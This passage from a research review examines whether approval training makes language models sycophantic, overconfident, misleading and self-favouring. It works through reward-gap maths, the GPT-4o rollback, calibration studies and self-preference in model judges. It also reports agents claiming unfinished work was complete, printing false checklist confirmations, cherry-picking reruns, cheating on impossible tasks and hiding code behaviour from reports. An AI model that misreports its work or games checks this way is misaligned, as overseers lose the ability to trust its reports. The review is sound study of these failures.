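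$$\frac{0.4\,e^{2 \times 0.5}}{0.4\,e^{2 \times 0.5} + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

With $\beta$ at 10, the same calculation gives 0.99, so a model that was wrong less than half the time is now almost always wrong, even though the graders' preference hasn't changed.

The factor $p(1-p)$ also means that a model's existing knowledge can limit how much weak optimization changes its behavior. If the model says nitrogen only 1% of the time, the factor is about 0.01, so the behavior hardly changes.

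Strong optimization can have a different effect because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of the agreeing responses score −0.5 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 3. Agreement has the lower average reward, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the rate of agreement falls from 40% to 39.8%. With $\beta$ at 2 it rises to 96%, and nearly all of that comes from the charming responses. A reward model that scores corrections higher on average can therefore still produce a sycophantic assistant.

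### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons in the training data between an agreeing response and a correcting one, since only these measure which kind graders prefer. The log-odds for each pair are the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing response's chance of winning to its chance of losing. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly and there is enough data, the average of these log-odds has the same sign as the reward gap.

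The reward can favor correction even if an agreeing response usually beats most of the corrections it's compared with. Suppose the agreeing response beats each of nine mediocre corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The nine narrow wins contribute log-odds of about 0.41 each and the heavy loss contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

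Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why graders might favor agreement. They may prefer a response that seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and reward the response that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the responses.

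To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and corrections did for the rest. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

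Studies of human preference data also find a small bias toward agreeing with the user. In one set of advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found validation in 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 percentage points, and the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

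Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The datasets differed most on claims about morals or relationships that the grader had marked as invalid. On those claims, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. That fits the conjecture about people who grade answers to their own prompts, although the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

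Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, $\lambda$, from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the sodium bicarbonate example with constant rewards, this penalty is 0.5, which equals the reward gap, and it returns the agreement rate to 40%. It doesn't make the model more accurate than it was before the reinforcement step. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs during training, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers have not tested whether their minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training better than cruder penalties do.

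### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become far too flattering, and the company soon withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A longer account, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, described a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal.

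The reward gap helps explain how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores correction 0.2 higher than agreement, while users' thumbs ratings score agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If the thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the combined gap is −0.13 and training reduces sycophancy. If they make up 30%, the gap is +0.01 and training slightly increases sycophancy. Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias.

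User approval helped shape the model's weights and also helped OpenAI decide which model to release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, reports that some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that the company launched it after users rated it favorably in trials against the existing version.

The episode is good evidence that approval signals can cause sycophancy in a widely used product, though it isn't a controlled experiment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. Outsiders can't rerun the training without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to measure its effect.

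### Sycophancy without approval

Approval training is not the only cause of sycophancy, because base models are sycophantic too. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then a question with two possible answers. Anthropic's models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's opinion, and did so about equally often regardless of how much reinforcement learning they had received, even if they had received none. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn the tendency from online conversations between people who share similar views.

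An independent researcher then ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The base model davinci-002 sided with the user 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, and a later run on the base version of GPT-4 gave 56.7%. Two post-trained models sided with the user at least 90% of the time. The companies' base models may have differed because they learned from different text. A base model's answer also depends heavily on the prompt, because the model predicts how a document continues, and some documents contain more agreement than others.

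Open models, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, have since helped to clarify the dispute. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such copies from five model lineages. A claim in the prompt pulled every base model's answer towards it. However, when a user objected to an answer already given, base models rarely dropped it, while every post-trained model did so. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right, since base models do defer to claims, but post-training adds another kind of sycophancy.

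Post-training has several stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy as base models, after training to imitate example answers, after preference training and in their final form. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses on the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues and on the ELEPHANT questions.

| Test | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
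|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came before preference training. Across three tests, the third on factual questions, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. An older paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), similarly reports that Flan-PaLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than its base model.

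OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came from its last stage of training, which based the reward on checkable results rather than anyone's preferences. Yang and colleagues do not explain why this stage made the model agree more with people's opinions.

These results don't completely rule out approval training as a cause of flattery. Many of the example answers that the open models imitated came from larger commercial models, which had already gone through approval training. Even if an open model learned to flatter by imitation, without ever being rewarded for it, the flattery may have originated in the commercial models' approval training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the commercial models' training data are secret.

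Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, show how preference training can pass on sycophancy even when its examples look harmless. They counted how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer after a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. (Yang and colleagues found a much smaller increase at the same stage, using different questions and longer objections.)

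Half of the preference data came from a shortcut called delta learning. For each prompt, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "preferred" answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "rejected" answer. Nobody compared the two, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer would be better. But the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who objected. Training only on these pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

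The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, and none of the pairs showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. The researchers also found that the data did not teach a general preference for agreement, contrary to what the explanation by Shapira and colleagues would suggest. About 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with the user, and when only one of the two endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Learning to write more like the large model and less like the small one somehow also taught the trained model the large model's deference.

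The covariance formula can still describe how optimization changes the model, because training may implicitly reward giving in to the user on prompts it never included. The reward gap doesn't have to come from graders who like agreement. This weakens the case for blaming human annotators in particular, since developers could produce a sycophantic model without collecting anyone's preferences.

### What sycophancy implies about a stake

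Several experiments nevertheless provide strong evidence that sycophancy can be a selection effect, because they come close to training copies of one model on opposite preferences. Blank and colleagues did this by swapping labels. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer less validating answers whenever human writers had not validated the user. Before this training, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did on new advice questions. Afterward, it validated them 12 points less often than people did.

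Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language model as the grader. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For every value, a copy of Llama 3.2 trained to display it agreed inappropriately more often than a copy trained to suppress it. The average difference was only 3 percentage points, but it grew throughout training. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions, so rewarding good qualities doesn't always encourage agreement.

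None of this requires the model to represent approval. The derivation by Shapira and colleagues works for any feature of a response that is associated with higher reward, including length and the use of bullet points as well as agreement.

Some of the findings look like approval-tracking, but other causes may play a part. The assistants in the 2023 tests praised an argument more when the user liked it. They could have done so because praise often follows words like "I really like the argument", without estimating what this user would accept. Base models already shift their answers towards claims in the prompt, before any grader has rewarded them for it. The models in Meta's tests agreed more with people who seemed closed to disagreement, but the closed and open users had sent different messages, so their openness may not explain the whole difference.

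In most sycophancy tests, the answer that matches the user's opinion is also the one the user would presumably welcome, so a habit of agreeing and a drive for approval predict the same behavior. To separate them, testers need a user who will reject the answer the model would give out of habit, like the lender who wanted to hear the problems with her friend's business plan. A high rate of agreement is also not evidence of a welfare interest.

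## Does approval training make models overstate what they know and what they did?

In sycophancy tests, the user usually gives an opinion that the model can agree with. Many real requests contain no opinion, but someone who asks for a date of birth or a working program may still prefer an answer that sounds certain or a report that everything is finished. If graders share this preference, approval training could teach models to overstate what they know and what they have done.

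### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

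$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, which fall into three bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | 0 points |
| Middle | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
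| High | 50 | 96% | 38 (76%) | 20 points |

The error is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 13$ points. All of it comes from overconfidence, but the formula ignores direction, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would have the same score. The error can also be zero when the confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong answers, as with a model that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident in every answer.

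Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how post-training changes this error. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and read each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to options A, B, C and D. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, then tested its post-trained version with the same prompt and again with the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns. The table gives the calibration error in points. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

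| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format raised them by a further 1.1 and 2.7 points. In all three model families, calibration worsened less in the larger model. The small Gemma model ended with a calibration error of 42 points while answering 58% of the questions correctly, which is about the error it would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer.

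The same models did much worse when they had to put their confidence into words. In a second experiment, the researchers showed each model all four options in turn, three of them wrong, and asked for a percentage. The average error was 39 points for the base models and 61 points for the post-trained models in the chat format. So a base model's good calibration is mostly a property of its probabilities and doesn't carry over to its statements about itself, but post-training made both worse. (The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.)

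Post-training includes imitation as well as reward, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of approval training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work attributing miscalibration mainly to instruction tuning and training on model-written text.

### Why reward disturbs calibration

A comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning comes closer to isolating the effect of reward. OpenAI's charts, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterward. The paper also explains that base models tend to be calibrated because a model that could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down would not have finished training.

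A small example shows why reward changes this. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the evidence in the training text makes A the right answer 70% of the time and B the right answer 30% of the time, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to A. Next-word training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual continuation, so its average penalty is

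$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p$ is 0.7, the calibrated value. Now suppose that the model instead earns one point for each right answer. Its average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. When $\beta$, the penalty weight from the first section, is 0.1, the best policy answers A 99% of the time, up from 70%.

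The grader is perfectly accurate and nobody in this example favors confidence, so a rise in calibration error measured from a model's probabilities is weak evidence that approval taught the model to oversell itself. Users normally see statements such as "I'm certain" or "I think" rather than those probabilities, and the statements depend on different pressures.

### What graders reward

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two small open models before and after preference training, asking them to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a wide range of ratings before the training and mostly ratings near the top afterward. Both had already learned from example answers before preference training, so imitation doesn't explain the difference.

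The researchers looked for a cause in reward models. They took responses from a standard test set for reward models and added a line to each that gave a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, whether the test set marked the response as better or worse. When the better response had the low confidence score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models rated the worse one higher much more often than they had without the scores.

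The covariance formula that describes how training amplifies agreement implies that such a preference should make confident statements more common. The researchers tested this by training the reward model further to prefer high confidence on the better responses and low confidence on the worse ones, then using it to train a new copy of the assistant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error 6.44 points lower than after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Another copy that practiced stating its confidence on the same prompts, but with the original reward model, was less well calibrated, so the improvement came from the changed reward model rather than the practice.

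A second method leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores. Let $\hat r$ be the reward for a response with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ the running average of such rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the average is 1.0, a response worth 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. A response worth 0.5 receives 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. High confidence now increases the reward only for responses that are better than average.

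This is good evidence that overstated confidence can be a selection effect, since changing what the reward favors changes how sure the model says it is. But neither method uses the correct answers, so "better than average" still means scored above average by the reward model. On questions where graders prefer a wrong answer, the corrections would teach a model to be confident in it. The experiments also don't show whether annotators share the preference for high confidence. Ordinary preference data seldom contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models' preference may have carried over from some related feature, such as an assertive tone.

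A grader that doesn't favor confident answers can still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by writing it down and can't lose anything, so "I don't know" is never the best response. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, used a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions could still lead the model to score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

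Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right should then answer only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering.

The exam argument is about training in general, not approval training specifically. Many of these benchmarks score answers against a key or by running tests, without anyone's approval, and they affect models mostly because developers train and choose models to do well on them. The argument also rests on incentives, not on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules. Some evidence points the other way. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced false statements, including conspiracy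 theories and common misconceptions. Approval can improve accuracy when graders know the right answer, but it causes problems when they don't.

### Wrong answers that people accept

If graders can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a model could earn more approval by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with a common form of RLHF on two tasks with checkable answers, then had people judge outputs from before and after training.

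In the reading task, the model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a hard problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. In both tasks, the researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgments.

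The researchers used two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human data to train a reward model for programming, so they used simple tests as a stand-in. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. The correlation between this reward and human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the human judgments themselves.

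The table shows the change in how often evaluators accepted outputs of any kind, and the share of wrong outputs that they accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

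Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting careless.

Wrong outputs became harder to catch after training. The reading model invented evidence both before and after, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and included plausible statistics afterward. The model also stopped making slips such as starting by defending one answer and ending by defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

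Wen and colleagues also trained models with reward for true correctness, to test whether the flawed reward was responsible. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. The wrong answers were therefore so persuasive because training rewarded what looked right, not because it used reinforcement learning. For the programs, however, looking right meant passing two automatic tests, so this part of the experiment shows a model exploiting a weak check that resembles human approval.

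The test is a limited guide to current chatbots. The models had only about 7 billion weights each, and the researchers didn't vary the evaluators' skill. People with an hour to spend on each answer might have caught more errors. The reading task also required the model to argue for whichever answer it chose, so it couldn't admit doubt. The task therefore shows that approval training can make a model's case for a wrong answer more convincing, but not that it would lead a model to argue for an answer when it could admit doubt instead.

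### Reports of finished work

Later research has looked at agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent usually ends with a report, which its user may rely on because checking the work would take nearly as long as doing it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that hide failures and claim to have done things they didn't do. In one illustration, an agent's download tool doesn't work, and it makes up the contents of the missing file instead of reporting the problem.

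Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) gives the fullest account of such behavior in everyday use. It draws mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and said it had finished. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, where failure would be less obvious. Its reports contained long lists of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and either left out the gaps or mentioned them where a reader could easily miss them.

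In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so its tasks could run in parallel and users could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model also added no way to interrupt tasks and didn't test the new code. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. The report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and told him the job was done.

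Greenblatt tried to prevent this with a checklist that an agent had to complete before it could stop. Some agents skipped steps or cited time constraints that didn't exist. To exit, an agent had to print a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and the whole checklist, and sometimes agents printed it when it was false. He writes that he almost never saw an agent volunteer doubts about whether it had done a good job.

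These are one expert's observations, and he gives several reasons not to generalize from them. He often has agents work unsupervised for long periods on very hard tasks that are difficult to check, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. For many of his examples, he isn't sure how much of the problem comes from the model's inclinations and how much from its limited ability. He thinks training rewarded poor work when graders couldn't check it properly, but this is an informed guess because he had no comparison model with different training.

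Even if he is right about the cause, not all of this has to involve approval. An agent might learn to stop early because its training penalized length, or because it failed whenever it ran out of room for more text. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching that limit. Opus 4.6 has room for five times as much text and left tasks badly incomplete less often, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to the extra room. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, still includes advice for when the model stops before the work is done.

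The case for a preference-based cause is stronger for the glossy reports, because a grader who can't check the work has to rely on its description. Kousha and Thelwall's *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) suggests that model graders could also be swayed by how work is described. It reports ChatGPT's scores for 99,245 articles that universities had submitted to Britain's national research assessment. Abstracts containing any of 282 phrases that claim novelty had higher average scores in all four main subject groups. ChatGPT also tended to rank them higher than the assessment's own average scores for their departments would suggest. The researchers caution that papers that claim novelty may really be more novel, so the phrases themselves may not have raised the scores.

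Agents do make such claims when their work doesn't justify them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialized chips and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

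The write-ups made the methods look better than they were. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look useful. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of its measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

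This evidence is firmer than Greenblatt's in one respect, because researchers could compare each write-up with a full record of the experiments behind it. But it covers only one research problem and a handful of models, so it doesn't show how often agents oversell.

Measured rates are easier to find for cheating than for overselling. Greenblatt cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model. On tasks that were impossible to do honestly, the model cheated about 20% of the time even when clearly told not to, much as earlier models had.

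A model that cheats less may not report its work more honestly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests from November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across a benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2's rate looked even lower at first because some of its reports gave different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code was doing. Overall, Fable 5.2 seemed to exaggerate about as often as Opus 5.5.

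### Did the model know better?

A model can overstate a claim because it has no way of knowing that the claim is wrong, or because training has rewarded it for sounding sure whatever it knows. It can also have the information that its work falls short and present the work as better anyway, and only this third case resembles what people usually mean by overselling.

Models give many false answers because they don't know the right ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The error rate depends on how many of these facts appear only once in the training text, which helps estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

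But ignorance doesn't explain why a model answers when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such inconsistency is a sign of uncertainty, and researchers use it to detect invented answers. The model's probabilities reflected a doubt that its replies didn't express, as one would expect if training had favored definite answers. This example can't show that training did favor them, because there is no copy of DeepSeek-V3 trained with a different reward for comparison. The experiments by Leng and colleagues include that comparison and are the best evidence that training rewards this style of answering.

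When a model's report on finished work leaves something out, the model's own record often contains it. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. The agent that had reported a successful setup also knew about the errors when he asked. Epoch AI found more direct evidence in the models' written reasoning, where both recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described some of them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so ignorance is very unlikely to explain its write-up.

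A model's admission after the fact is weaker evidence than a note it made at the time. A model asked whether its work is complete will reread its record to look for gaps, and it may find one that played no part in the original report. The question can also hint that something is wrong. When Greenblatt asked for a review of work that had no particular problem, one agent repeatedly asked him where the problem was. He thinks much of the overselling comes from something like motivated reasoning and learned rules of thumb, without a deliberate plan to mislead. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the inflated results reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

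Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception inside their programming model using a probe, a small program that classifies text by examining a model's internal activity. The probe detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to satisfy weak tests. Their model may not have represented its programs as faulty, or the probe may have learned to recognize something specific to deliberate sabotage.

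Even clear evidence that a model knew its work was incomplete wouldn't show that it was trying to win acceptance. It might write a triumphant summary simply because training rewarded such summaries, without using the information in its record about what was unfinished.

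## Do models judge their own answers more favourably?

Developers often ask a model to check its own work. A coding agent may review its own changes before anyone merges them, and a chatbot may rate its draft before the user sees it. These checks are of little use if the model judges its own work too leniently. An agent that downplays unfinished work in a report might also downplay it in a review.

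### Quality, familiarity or authorship

Suppose two models each summarize a news article, and one of them, asked to choose the better summary, picks its own. Its summary may be better. The model may also favor familiar wording, and its own wording is bound to be familiar because it consists of words the model found probable. Or the model may favor the summary because it wrote it. Only this last explanation suggests that the model has a stake in its output. To test it separately, researchers have to keep the text the same and change who appears to have written it.

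In most early studies, models judged their own texts against different texts written by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. All three favored their own, a tendency known as self-preference. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, much narrower margins than GPT-4 gave itself.

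GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models that recognized them best also preferred them most. This suggested that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledged that the correlation couldn't prove it. In a smaller test, they labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

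Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued instead that models favor their own text because it is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. Models gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human judges did, whether or not the model had written it.

A judge may also favour its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions the judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference. On a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about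 43%, a difference of 19 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 36% to almost nothing.

Across reruns of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the rerun of the news-summary experiment, the preference reversed, and GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some self-preference remained on other tasks, mostly in larger models. The control doesn't show whether the remainder comes from familiarity or authorship, because the two wrong answers are different texts.

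Clear criteria don't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Most judges were more likely to pass a failing program if they had written it. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs at 20 times the rate it wrongly passed programs by unrelated models, though both rates were low, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. The difference could also arise without favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem will write a program that fits its misunderstanding, and may then approve the program for the same reason.

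*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a link between self-recognition and harmful self-preference, in which a model prefers its own answer even though it is worse. In these cases, the correlation between choosing an answer and identifying it as one's own was 0.63. But a model might also identify an answer as its own because it prefers that answer.

### The same code in a different turn

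Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the text fixed. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on code and on computer tasks such as handling email. In the code experiments, a model wrote a patch, a set of changes meant to fix a problem in a program. It then rated the patch in one of three settings:

- In the baseline, the patch appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation.
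- In the previous-turn setting, it appeared as the assistant's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the patch and the rating were part of a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same output more favourably when it appears as one's own earlier work. Khullar and colleagues found it in every model they tested, though not in every task.

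They measured the harm by how well the ratings separated patches that passed a program's tests from patches that failed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. It therefore misranked about one pair in a hundred in the baseline, but eight and eleven in a hundred when the patches appeared as its own.

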